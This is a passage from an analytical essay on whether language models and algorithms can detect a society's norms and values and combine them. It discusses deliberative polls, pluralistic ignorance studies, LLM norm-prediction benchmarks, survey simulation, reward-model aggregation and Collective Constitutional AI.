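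The experiments with bets support a more modest version. An all-knowing designer might predict that a participant will choose the safer bet but ask a higher price for the long shot. It still might not know which bet she really prefers, because there may be no such preference. To act on her behalf, it would have to decide whether to go by her choice or her prices, and its knowledge of her might not settle that. Yudkowsky proposed working out what people would want if they knew more. His proposal faces the same problem wherever the result depends on how the machine asks the question.

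Buchanan's point about outcomes also has some merit. A designer could give every family the house it would have bought, but no family would then have bought its house or had the chance to refuse it. Whether that matters depends on why people value markets, and it would not matter to someone who cares only about who ends up with which house.

Buchanan's argument is most convincing when the options are unfamiliar or hard to choose between. It is much less convincing for basic preferences, such as not wanting to be tortured, which people have without entering a market or holding a debate.

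### A weekend in Dallas

Political discussion is another process in which people might discover what they want or come to want something new. In September 2019, researchers brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to Dallas for an experiment called America in One Room, and all but three stayed to the end.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the deliberation worked. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before they saw any material. They then read briefings with arguments for and against each proposal, and discussed the proposals over a long weekend in groups of about thirteen with trained moderators. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Nobody had to vote in public or reach a consensus. Before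 leaving, participants rated the proposals again confidentially. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times without joining the discussions.

Many participants changed their minds:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
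| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Create a government savings bond for every newborn child | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The control group's views hardly changed. The two parties began far apart on 26 of the proposals, with many members of each at opposite ends of the scale. Their average positions moved closer on 22 of these. One of the exceptions was the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, which Republicans came to oppose slightly more.

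These are large changes for one weekend, and they can be interpreted in two ways. Bzdek's *Can deliberation save democracy?* reports Fishkin's explanation from a recent book. Many Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and caused crime. They learned that these immigrants pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates. Democrats learned what the bonds for newborns would cost. On this account, the participants were like Fred, who asked for the wrong box because he was wrong about where the diamond was. Their values stayed the same, and they found out which policies those values supported.

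But facts alone do not seem to have been enough. Fishkin and colleagues mention earlier experiments of the same kind in which people who received the information without the discussion hardly changed their opinions. Larry Diamond, one of the researchers in Dallas, told Stanford News (2021) that the participants got to know one another and developed empathy. Many had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and talked about them. By the end of the weekend, Democrats and Republicans each rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly on a scale from 0 to 100.

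Someone who learns that a new friend's cousin might be deported has learned a fact. If they then come to care about the cousin, their values have changed, unless they already cared about people in that position and had not thought of them. The participants' policy ratings cannot distinguish these possibilities, because each could produce the same fall in support.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) also reports a follow-up with the participants. The researchers combined answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average participant moved from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but was back at 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, the average rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. The weekend had no clear lasting effect on policy views compared with the control group.

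In voting intentions just before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among the participants and by only 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more interested in politics and more confident in their own opinions. Some of the gap probably existed already, since the participants were slightly more liberal than the control group from the start. When the researchers allowed for people's earlier views and backgrounds, the remaining difference was mostly among those near the middle of the scale. This evidence is suggestive but less convincing than the changes over the weekend itself, which don't depend on the two groups having started out alike.

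Most of the change disappeared, which is odd if the discussions revealed what the participants had valued all along. Fishkin and colleagues answer that memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news. Participants may have forgotten what they learned about taxes and gone back to a policy that didn't suit their values. Or they may have had one set of priorities in a room full of new friends and another at home. Nobody asked them to compare the two. It would have been useful to show people both sets of answers ten months later, remind them of the facts and ask which they stood by.

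Fishkin and colleagues describe the aim of deliberative polling as finding out what the public "would really think" under good conditions. What people would think after a weekend of briefings and discussion is a matter of fact, and so is what they ordinarily think. If the briefings are accurate, the views people would hold after the weekend are a better guide to which policies serve their aims. But it takes a further argument to show that the sympathies they feel at the event are more truly theirs than the ones they feel at home.

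### What a community cannot be wrong about

A whole group might seem less likely than its individual members to be wrong about its own institutions. If money exists because people accept something as money, it is hard to see how they could all be wrong about what money is. Amie Thomasson's *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003) develops this idea by contrasting institutions with natural kinds such as gold. Everyone could be ignorant of what makes something gold, and everything anyone believes about it could be false. People used gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers.

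Thomasson argues that money is different. On her account, something is money if and only if it meets conditions that the group accepts as sufficient for being money. The members can't all be wrong about those conditions, because the conditions are sufficient only if the members accept them. Foreigners can still misunderstand another country's money completely, since their acceptance doesn't count. Members can also be wrong about particular objects, and could all take a good forgery for a real banknote.

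It also doesn't apply to everything social. Thomasson notes that a population can be bigoted without anyone believing that it is. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, takes up her examples of recessions and racism. An economy can be in recession even if nobody has noticed or has the concept of a recession. Racism requires people to look down on others as members of a different group, but they don't need a concept of racism and may sincerely deny being racist.

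Khalidi adds some cases of his own. Suppose two countries let a border skirmish drag on for years, with thousands of casualties, and neither ever declares war. Historians may correctly call it a war even if nobody thought of it as one at the time. People need to have the idea of war for there to be wars at all, he thinks, but they don't have to recognise each one. He distinguishes such cases from offices like prime minister, which nobody can hold without recognition:

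| | Must people have the idea for there to be any? | Must people recognise each case? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recession, racism | No | No |
| Money, war | Yes | No |
| Prime minister, permanent resident | Yes | Yes |

Searle eventually accepted that recessions can exist without anyone recognising them, but called them "fallouts" of facts that people do recognise, such as facts about money. He may be right about that, but people can still overlook a recession.

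Even where a group's acceptance creates an institution, the members may know very little about it. *Institutional Externalism* points out that most people have only a rough idea of what a chief executive may do, or of what they agreed to when they last updated their music software. They defer to laws and contracts. On this view, they accept whatever the proper procedure produces as binding, without knowing what it has produced. So a country's citizens can all be wrong about what some forgotten tax law requires, even if they cannot be wrong that Parliament makes the law.

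A society can easily be wrong about its values. When people say "our town values fair dealing," they usually mean that people in the town deal fairly and would give something up to do so, not only that the town has adopted fair dealing as its official standard. The inhabitants can hardly all be mistaken about the official standard. But in the fuller sense, the town's values are more like racism than like money, because they depend on how people behave and what they feel, and the inhabitants could all have too flattering a picture of both.

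### Wrong about one another

People are especially likely to be wrong about what their neighbours think. Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. It can last a long time, because people who believe they are in the minority tend to keep quiet, and their silence leads others who share their view to believe they are in the minority too.

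*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes an experiment with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men came in groups of about thirty from the same part of the city, and many knew one another. The researchers asked each man privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then had him guess how many of the others in the room had said yes. 87% of the men said yes, but nearly three-quarters guessed too low.

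The researchers then told half of the men, chosen at random, the real figure for their group. Afterwards every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that helped women find jobs. Of the men who had learned the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. When the researchers called back three to five months later, 16% of the informed men and 6% of the others said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home. The share whose wives had been to an interview was also higher among the informed men, at 6% against 1%. Slightly more of the informed men's wives were working outside the home, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

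This is strong evidence that false beliefs about other men were holding some of the husbands back. The researchers gave them only a number, without any arguments about women's work, and it changed what some of them did. It also helps answer the worry that the men had merely said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. If the men had suspected that of one another, the number should not have affected them much.

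The experiment still leaves the men's own commitment uncertain, because about two-thirds of those who learned the figure took the gift card. Some of their wives may already have had jobs or not wanted one, while some of the men may have approved of women working in general but not of their own wives doing so. The 87% also covers only young husbands, not their wives, parents or employers, and a man might care more about his father's disapproval than about the opinions of the other men in the room.

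People also seem to misjudge one another about climate change, and on a much larger scale. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. In the survey, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but when people guessed what share of others in their country would do so, the average guess was only 43%. People underestimated the willingness of others in every country surveyed.

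This gap is harder to interpret than the one in Riyadh because nobody had to pay anything. People who say they would give up 1% of their income might not do it when asked to pay. A respondent who guessed 43% may have been wrong about what others would tell an interviewer but closer to the truth about what they would do. Uncertainty can also produce part of such a gap. Someone who has no idea may guess about half, which is too low whenever a large majority says yes. That can't be the whole explanation here, since the average guess was below half.

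Pluralistic ignorance is consistent with Thomasson's argument, because people can be right that a norm is in force but wrong about what others think of it.

### Two reports on the same town

Suppose a pollster and an anthropologist study the town with the Sunday norm before the council passes any by-law. The pollster holds a secret ballot and reports that the town doesn't mind Sunday opening, by 70 to 30. The anthropologist spends a summer there and reports that the town forbids it. Both are right, because the pollster counted private opinions and the anthropologist described the norm in force.

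Some of the people who scold the shopkeeper for Sunday trade may be among the seventy who don't mind it. They may join in because they don't want their neighbours to think them lax, and everyone who hears them then has one more reason to believe that the town objects.

Publishing the ballot might break this circle, as it did for some of the husbands in Riyadh. But it might also achieve little, because the thirty who do mind could go on scolding, and a shopkeeper might decide that thirty angry customers were too many.

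The pollster's figure could also include people who have no real opinion. Suppose forty of the hundred have never thought about Sunday opening and answer at random. About twenty of them will say they don't mind, so only about fifty of the seventy who say they don't mind, and about ten of the thirty who object, have a real opinion. If the pollster came back a year later, he would again find about seventy who didn't mind, although about twenty of the forty would have switched sides. These random changes would roughly cancel out, so a stable total doesn't show that everyone has a settled view.

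A shopkeeper who wants to know what will happen if she opens next Sunday should listen to the anthropologist. The ballot is more useful to a council considering a change to the rules, but the results may change once people have to discuss the question. The forty who had never thought about it might hear for the first time from a shop assistant who would lose her only day off with her children, or from the shopkeeper who has to close on Saturday as well.

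## Whether machines can detect a society's norms and values

The pollster and the anthropologist had to visit the town, but a language model might not need to, because its training text describes in great detail how people behave and what others say about their behavior. Researchers have begun to compare models' answers about norms and values with what people report, choose or recommend. The models do very well on some of these tests and badly on others, partly because the tests cover different facts.

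### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

Most people have a view about crying on a bus, even though no published rule covers it. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested whether language models could estimate such views. They used ratings collected from 555 Americans in January 2023. There were also 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 situations. Participants rated how appropriate each behaviour was, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each participant rated only some of the scenarios, and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

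The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating for each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and every one of the 555 participants was further from the average than that. The researchers later repeated the test with three newer models. Since participants could give only whole numbers, they also rounded the models' estimates:

| Model | Average error | Participants beaten | Participants beaten after rounding |
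| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favours the models because they had to predict the average rating, while participants gave their own. A woman may know that most people don't mind phone calls on buses and still give them a 2 because she hates them, and the test counts her rating as an error. Strimling and colleagues answer that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, not a personal taste. That is probably true of many of the ratings, but nobody will know how much the difference in tasks matters until researchers ask people to predict the average too, as the paper suggests.

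Comparing the models with a small group would be fairer than comparing them with one person, because averaging partly cancels out individual quirks. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large a group would match the models. The average rating for a typical scenario had a standard error of 0.32 with 40 ratings, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40). If the ratings followed a bell curve, one person's rating would typically be about 1.6 points from the average, and the mean of six people's ratings about 0.66 points from it. GPT-4.5 therefore did roughly as well as the average of six random Americans' ratings, and the other models about as well as the average of three to five, which is still useful when no such group is available.

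It is less clear which fact the models detected. Suppose a researcher asked people in the town with the Sunday norm how appropriate it is to open a shop on Sunday. Someone who doesn't mind it herself, but believes that her neighbours do, could answer from her own attitude or from theirs. The average would therefore mix private attitudes with beliefs about other people's attitudes. This hardly matters for fighting in church, where the two agree, but it matters a great deal in cases of pluralistic ignorance, where they differ, and the ratings cannot show which scenarios those are.

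### Mistakes that several models share

GPT-4.5 gave reading in church a rating of 2.73, while the participants' average was 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the participants were thinking of hymns and prayers, and that the model's estimate fits someone reading privately during the service. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low, while GPT-5 rated it 1.62 points too high. The four estimates average about 4.5, still almost two points too low.

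Averaging the four models' estimates doesn't help for mumbling at the movies, because all four were between two and three points too low. The participants' average was 4.0, perhaps because mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

These are extreme cases, but the models' errors tended to go in the same direction across all 555 scenarios. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.49. If the four models made independent errors of equal size, averaging their estimates would halve the typical error. With a correlation of 0.49, averaging would reduce it by only about a fifth, and adding more similar models could not reduce it by more than about 30%.

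Even models from different companies do not make independent judgments, as the jury theorem requires, probably because they are trained on much of the same text. If a town council consulted four of them and got the same answer from each, the agreement would be weaker confirmation than it seemed.

### Imitating individual respondents

An average of 4.5 could mean that everyone is lukewarm, or that half approve and half are appalled. To find out how opinions are distributed, researchers ask models to imitate individuals. A prompt might describe a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio with a college degree and ask how she would answer a survey question. They repeat this with many profiles and count the answers.

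Argyle and colleagues popularised the method in 2023. As *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) describes it, they gave a model the backgrounds of real survey participants. They reported that the resulting "silicon samples" reproduced different groups' answers and the connections between people's backgrounds, attitudes and behaviour. In 2024, Park and colleagues based their simulated people on interviews instead of short profiles. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), interviews make the imitation more faithful because they contain information about the particular person.

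Later tests of simulations based on short profiles have been much less encouraging. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with a lookup table that predicts a person will give the most common answer among real people with a similar profile. On ten questions from an American survey, the table correctly predicted 59% of individual answers, and the best model equalled it. On sixteen questions from a survey of 63 countries, the table was right 39% of the time and the best model 28%.

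The models were much better at estimating how a whole population's answers were distributed, especially when asked directly for percentages. But they greatly exaggerated how much people's answers depend on traits such as political views. For example, Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but explained about 67% in one of the simulations.

Total figures can hide this kind of mistake. Suppose that forty of the town's hundred inhabitants go to church, and that a simulation correctly finds that thirty people mind Sunday opening:

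| | Churchgoers who mind | Others who mind | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real inhabitants | 18 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 30 |
| Simulated inhabitants | 30 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 30 |

A council that relied on the simulation would conclude that only churchgoers objected. It might offer to keep shops shut during services, which would leave a dozen people who never go to church still angry. Chen and colleagues found errors like this when they looked for the group with the most extreme views on each question. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large, and in at least half the cases they picked the wrong group as the most extreme. The larger models stereotyped people at least as much as the smallest one, so greater capability alone may not fix the problem.

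Simulated respondents also vary too little within groups. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) mentions a 2024 audit by Bisbee and colleagues in which about a third of the relationships between people's characteristics and their answers came out in the wrong direction. The paper also cites evidence that models make members of minority groups too alike, and in its own tests, accuracy fell for some identity groups. Such errors may barely change the overall result. If a group makes up 3% of a country, getting every member wrong would change the national figure by at most three points.

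Giving the model more information about each person helps. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), on attitudes to retirement, found that simulated people varied more when the model received a real person's other survey answers than when it received only demographic details. But someone has to survey those people first, and researchers who already have the answers may not need a language model. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* cites a study in which a purely statistical method did as well as the best simulated respondents.

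All these simulations are meant to capture private attitudes, or at least what people tell an interviewer. The training text is an awkward source for these because it comes from people who write in public and choose what to say there. Another study cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* found that models answer "too consistently". Real people are less consistent, and a simulation can easily give a clear opinion to each of the forty inhabitants who have never thought about Sunday opening.

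### Inferring values from choices

Another way to detect values is to look at what people choose. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that infers a society's values from many people's choices between two options.

The program needs data on people's choices, such as which of two trains each person would take, and judgments about which option does better on each value, such as which train is more comfortable. It uses the judgments to estimate a score for every option on every value, and the choices to estimate how much weight people give each value. It divides people into groups and estimates one set of weights per group. It repeatedly moves each person to the group whose weights best predict her choices, then adjusts each group's weights to fit its current members.

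Suppose the program has given two trains these scores:

| | Time | Cost | Comfort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast train | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cheap train | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

For someone who gives time a weight of 0.70, cost 0.04 and comfort 0.26, the fast train scores 0.77 (0.70 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.3 + 0.26 × 0.5) and the cheap one 0.51. For someone who gives time a weight of 0.05, cost 0.89 and comfort 0.06, the cheap train scores 0.77 and the fast one 0.34. The trains are invented, but the program found these weights for two groups of real travellers.

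The travellers were 388 people in Switzerland, who each made nine choices between train routes in a survey. The program matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices with one set of weights for everybody, and 84.5% with three sets. About 262 people cared mainly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as among travellers in general, and shoppers were nearly twice as common in the cost group. The program had no information about why people were travelling, so this is good evidence that the groups reflect real differences.

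These differences may reflect people's circumstances rather than their values. People in the cost group had lower incomes than average and were less likely to have a car. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that people's circumstances can lead them to make choices that don't match their values. For example, a student may take a cheap train because they have little money, while a miser may take the same train because they value saving.

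The meaning of "comfort" is also doubtful. Without asking the travellers, the researchers assumed that a route was more comfortable if its trains ran more often and it required fewer changes. When a route was better in one respect but not the other, they let the program determine which route was more comfortable. With a single group, the program gave comfort almost all the weight, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this freedom was the reason. If so, "comfort" partly meant whatever predicted people's choices. In a further experiment, a program that ignored the three values matched about 96% of the choices, but its scores were a poor guide to which route was faster, cheaper or more comfortable. Accurate predictions of people's choices are therefore weak evidence that a program has identified the reasons for them.

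The method also assumes that people agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. This is reasonable for travel time, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that it may fail in multicultural societies. It could also fail between two people in the same shop. The shopkeeper who closes on Saturday may think fairness means that she can open on as many days as her competitors, while her assistant thinks it means that all workers get the same day off. A program with only one score for fairness would have to score one of them as caring less about it.

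Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to sequences of decisions, again assuming a near-consensus about what each value means. In tests on simulated agents, the method reproduced about 97% of the firefighters' preferences and 91% of the drivers'. But the researchers had given these agents shared meanings and fixed weights, so the tests show that the method can work in a society that fits its assumptions, without showing that any human society fits them.

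Choices on a questionnaire about trains probably reveal private preferences quite well, but choices that other people can see are harder to interpret. If one shopkeeper closes on Sunday because she fears a scolding and another because she loves quiet Sundays, a program given only their opening hours would infer that they had the same values.

### Ninety societies

The American results are only weak evidence of how well models can estimate other countries' norms. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. They asked GPT-5 and three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to estimate each society's average ratings.

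All four models underestimated the differences between societies found in the survey, on average by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the survey results across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match.

This is compatible with the models' success in the United States. Fighting is less acceptable than reading almost everywhere, so a model can do well within one country without detecting much of what is distinctive there. The models did best on kissing and flirting and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more about cultural differences in kissing and flirting.

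Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. None of them reproduced the difference between Algerians' and Saudis' answers to the same Arabic questionnaire, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, the models' estimates were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four, but not especially close to Americans' actual answers.

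The respondents were not representative of their countries, since on average 70% of each sample were students. However, asking GPT-5 about students hardly improved its results. The wording of the prompt could also matter, since Li reports a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues which found that survey-based tests of models' cultural alignment gave unstable results. But when Eriksson and colleagues tried another wording and another rating scale, all four models still underestimated the differences.

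The models also rated behaviour as less acceptable, on average, than the respondents did. The eighty people who overestimate their neighbours' objections to Sunday opening make a similar mistake. The two errors may have a similar cause, if people are more likely to write about behaviour that annoys them than about behaviour they don't mind. But the survey recorded the same kind of rating as the American one, so it cannot separate respondents' private attitudes from their beliefs about others.

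### Advice on Danish radio

Most people who consult a chatbot about a social problem want advice, not a number from 0 to 9. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, collected 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. In one, a woman discovers that her partner has been going for walks with his ex-girlfriend and mentions it only when she asks. The researchers gave the dilemmas to several models, used other models to list the suggestions in each answer, and compared those suggestions with the panel's.

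The main score averages two measures. The first is the number of suggestions on which the model and the panel agree, as a share of the total they make. The second is how often they take the same side on suggestions that both discuss. The average scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.57. A small model from the French company Mistral came first, GPT-5 scored 0.52, and a model from a Danish provider came last.

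These scores do not mean that the models agreed with the panel about half the time, because the paper's formula counts a suggestion that both sides make once as an agreement but twice in the total. If a model gave the same five suggestions as the panel, the first measure would be 5/10, the second would be 1, and the average would be 0.75. The score also depends on style. A model that adds ten sensible ideas to the panel's five scores lower, and Kostiuk and colleagues note that the winning model tended to give shorter answers. The scores would be easier to interpret if we knew how a second panel of Danes would do.

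The programme records what well-known people are willing to recommend to a national audience. Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that guests may avoid controversial opinions. The panel is therefore a poor guide to what Danes privately think, but a fairly good one to what they can say without embarrassment, which is closer to the prevailing norm than their private opinions are.

### Testing for the norm in force

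A better test would ask a model for each fact separately. The Riyadh experiment measured two of these facts, the men's own views and their guesses about one another's views. If a model could predict both figures for a question with unpublished results, that would show it could distinguish private attitudes from perceived ones.

To test whether a model can detect the norm in force, researchers would also need to know what happens to people who break it. In the town, they could ask the model to predict how many people would complain and how many customers a shop would lose if it opened on a Sunday, then compare those predictions with what happens when a shop does open.

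A model that had learned about the town only from its newspaper would probably answer that question quite well. The thirty people who mind Sunday opening write letters to the editor, while the other seventy mostly keep quiet. The letters would lead the model to overestimate how many people mind, for much the same reason that eighty of the inhabitants do.

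## Whether machines can combine people's values into one answer

Even if the council could use a model to find out exactly what each of the town's hundred inhabitants thinks about Sunday opening, it would still not have a single answer. Someone has to combine the hundred views, and much of the result depends on what that person decides before calculating anything.

Combining people's values requires three kinds of decisions, which Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing is whose values count, measurement is how to find out what those people value, and aggregation is how to combine the results. Designers can't leave these decisions to society, because society has no combined answer until somebody has made them. Even a vote on whose values count requires someone to decide first who can vote.

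The result of the town's ballot depended on who was counted, what they were asked and how their answers were combined. Only inhabitants were counted, but if twenty shop assistants commute from the next village and all object to Sunday opening, including them changes the split from 70 to 30 to 70 to 50. The question was whether people minded Sunday opening, and "Should shop workers give up their Sundays?" might have produced a very different figure. The answers were then added up across the whole town. If the town had instead elected a council from nine wards, eight with eleven inhabitants and one with twelve, the thirty objectors could have won a majority. With six of them living in each of five eleven-person wards, they could have chosen five of the nine councillors.

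Baum's main worry is that people will exploit the choices involved in combining values. A designer could count everyone alive today or only those whom the decision affects. She could measure people's present values or the values they would hold after reflection, and she could weigh everyone equally or give more weight to strong feelings. There are respectable arguments for each option, so she can pick whichever produces the result she wanted and still sound principled.

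Outsiders can also change the result without changing the system's design. They can spread disinformation, frighten people away from voting or, at the extreme, kill those who disagree. Baum imagines a country that builds a very powerful AI system to follow the values of everyone alive. A rival country could then take control of the system's values by killing the people who built it. Baum also argues that past killings affect the result. Indigenous peoples, in his view, tend to place more value on nature and future generations, so a survey of humanity's values today would give these concerns less weight than if there had been no genocide. If AI systems ever counted as members of society, someone could win a vote by making more copies of them.

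Baum uses "manipulation" so broadly that it includes teaching ethics, which he approves of. He therefore needs a way to tell good manipulation from bad, and he argues that society's combined values cannot provide one. A rule that counts all living adults equally gives no reason not to kill some of them, because it stops counting people once they die. The reason has to come from existing law or from a moral principle that doesn't depend on the count.

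His most alarming cases concern machines that do not exist, and he notes that in 2024 the few AI systems built to follow a society's combined values were mainly for research. But companies already decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them whenever they train a chatbot on human ratings.

### What a score leaves out

In the standard method, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores each answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) point out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the raters are usually a small set of paid contractors, following instructions from an even smaller set of employees.

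The reward model usually relies on a formula that turns a difference between two scores into a prediction about raters:

chance that a rater picks A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the choices in the data. If 60 of 100 raters pick A, the best fit scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

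Now suppose that we could measure how much each rater gains or loses if the chatbot gives answer A instead of answer B:

| | 60 raters | 40 raters | Total effect of A | A's lead in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild disagreement | +1 each | −1 each | +20 | 0.41 |
| Serious harm | +1 each | −10 each | −340 | 0.41 |

Option A might be a joke that 60 people find slightly funnier than option B and 40 find deeply humiliating. The reward model received only the choices, 60 for A and 40 for B, so the scores are the same in both rows and don't reflect the harm to the 40.

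This assumes that people always pick the answer they prefer. In practice, someone with only a slight preference may waver, which gives some information about how strong her preference is. Suppose each rater's own choices follow the formula, with her gain or loss in place of the difference in scores. Those who gain 1 point from A would pick it about 73% of the time, and those who lose 10 would almost never pick it. A would then get only about 44% of the choices and would score 0.25 below B.

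But a person can't pick B more often than every time, whether she loses 10 points or 1,000 under A. If 20 raters lost 10 points each under A and the other 80 gained 1 point each, A would win with about 58% of the choices, although its total effect would be −120 points. This method therefore protects small groups with a great deal to lose the least.

Economists and computer scientists have studied this kind of training as a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when raters want different things and the data do not record who wanted what, the resulting scores rank answers as the Borda count would. In one version of the town's vote on parks, libraries and roads, parks beat libraries head-to-head, but libraries won the Borda count. A reward model trained on an equal number of comparisons of every pair would put libraries first. If the developers never showed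 anyone the roads option, the model would put parks first. Developers could therefore change the winner by changing which losing answers the raters see. One of the conditions in Arrow's theorem forbids this dependence on other options.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang asked how much worse off people could be, on average, under a trained model than under the best possible one. They assumed, as in the example with wavering raters, that people's choices partly reflect the strength of their preferences. They proved that in some settings, depending on which pairs of answers the raters compare, there is no limit to how badly the standard method can do. A method that looks for answers that do well in head-to-head votes has a much better guarantee. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much harm any actual chatbot does, but they do show that collecting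 more comparisons of the same kind would not always solve the problem.

### One agreement or several

Another response is to compute a separate agreement for each group of people instead of a single score for everyone. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this. Each person states how well each option serves each value, how much each value matters to them and how far they are willing to move from their views. The program links people whose views are close enough and gradually moves their views towards those of the people they are linked to. It breaks a link if keeping it would move someone further than they are willing to go.

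In one example, four friends rate how safe it is to travel by private car on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings are 7, 3, 3 and 1. The method penalises a compromise by the square of its distance from each person's rating, and the penalty is larger for people who care more about safety. With the weights in the example, the best single compromise would be about 3.1. That suits the two friends who said 3, but it is nearly four points below the rating of the friend who said 7. If she is unwilling to move that far, the method lets her stay out of the agreement.

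Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on data from a public consultation and a European survey of values, and report that its agreements suited individuals substantially better than those from earlier methods. Some improvement is almost inevitable, because several agreements can fit people more closely than one. A separate agreement for each person would fit perfectly, but it would not require anyone to agree with anyone else.

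How useful this is depends on whether people need the same answer. A chatbot can be blunt with one user and gentle with another, but a town's decision on whether to have a by-law about Sunday opening applies to the shopkeeper and her neighbours alike.

### Public votes on principles

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public for principles instead of ratings. Anthropic already trained its chatbot Claude with a "constitution", a list of principles. A language model uses the list to judge pairs of answers, replacing many of the human raters' judgments. In the joint project, called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults helped write an alternative list.

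The researchers used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Participants contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Polis grouped participants by how they voted and searched for statements with support in every group. The researchers removed duplicates, rewrote the most widely supported statements as principles and trained a model on them.

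Roughly half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's list did about as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics, and was less biased on a test of social stereotypes. This showed that a company could train a working model on principles from the public.

Looking for support in every group protects minorities better than counting votes does, but it also favours statements that are hard to object to. Polis measures this support, roughly, by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose it had sorted the town into its 40 churchgoers and its 60 other inhabitants. If 22 churchgoers and 48 others do not mind Sunday opening, "Shops may open on Sunday" would score 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44. If 90% of each group agreed that "shops should treat their workers fairly", that statement would score 0.81 and come first,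 though it would not help the council decide about Sunday opening.

Klingefjord and colleagues think this happened with the public's principles, which included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". They doubt that two people who vote for such a statement necessarily share a value. Although they had designed a rival method, their objection is sound, because people can agree that an AI should do the right thing while disagreeing about what the right thing is.

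The project mostly found agreement that already existed. Participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them, and the software identified the support those votes showed. How much the participants agreed is less certain, because people can support the same words for incompatible reasons.

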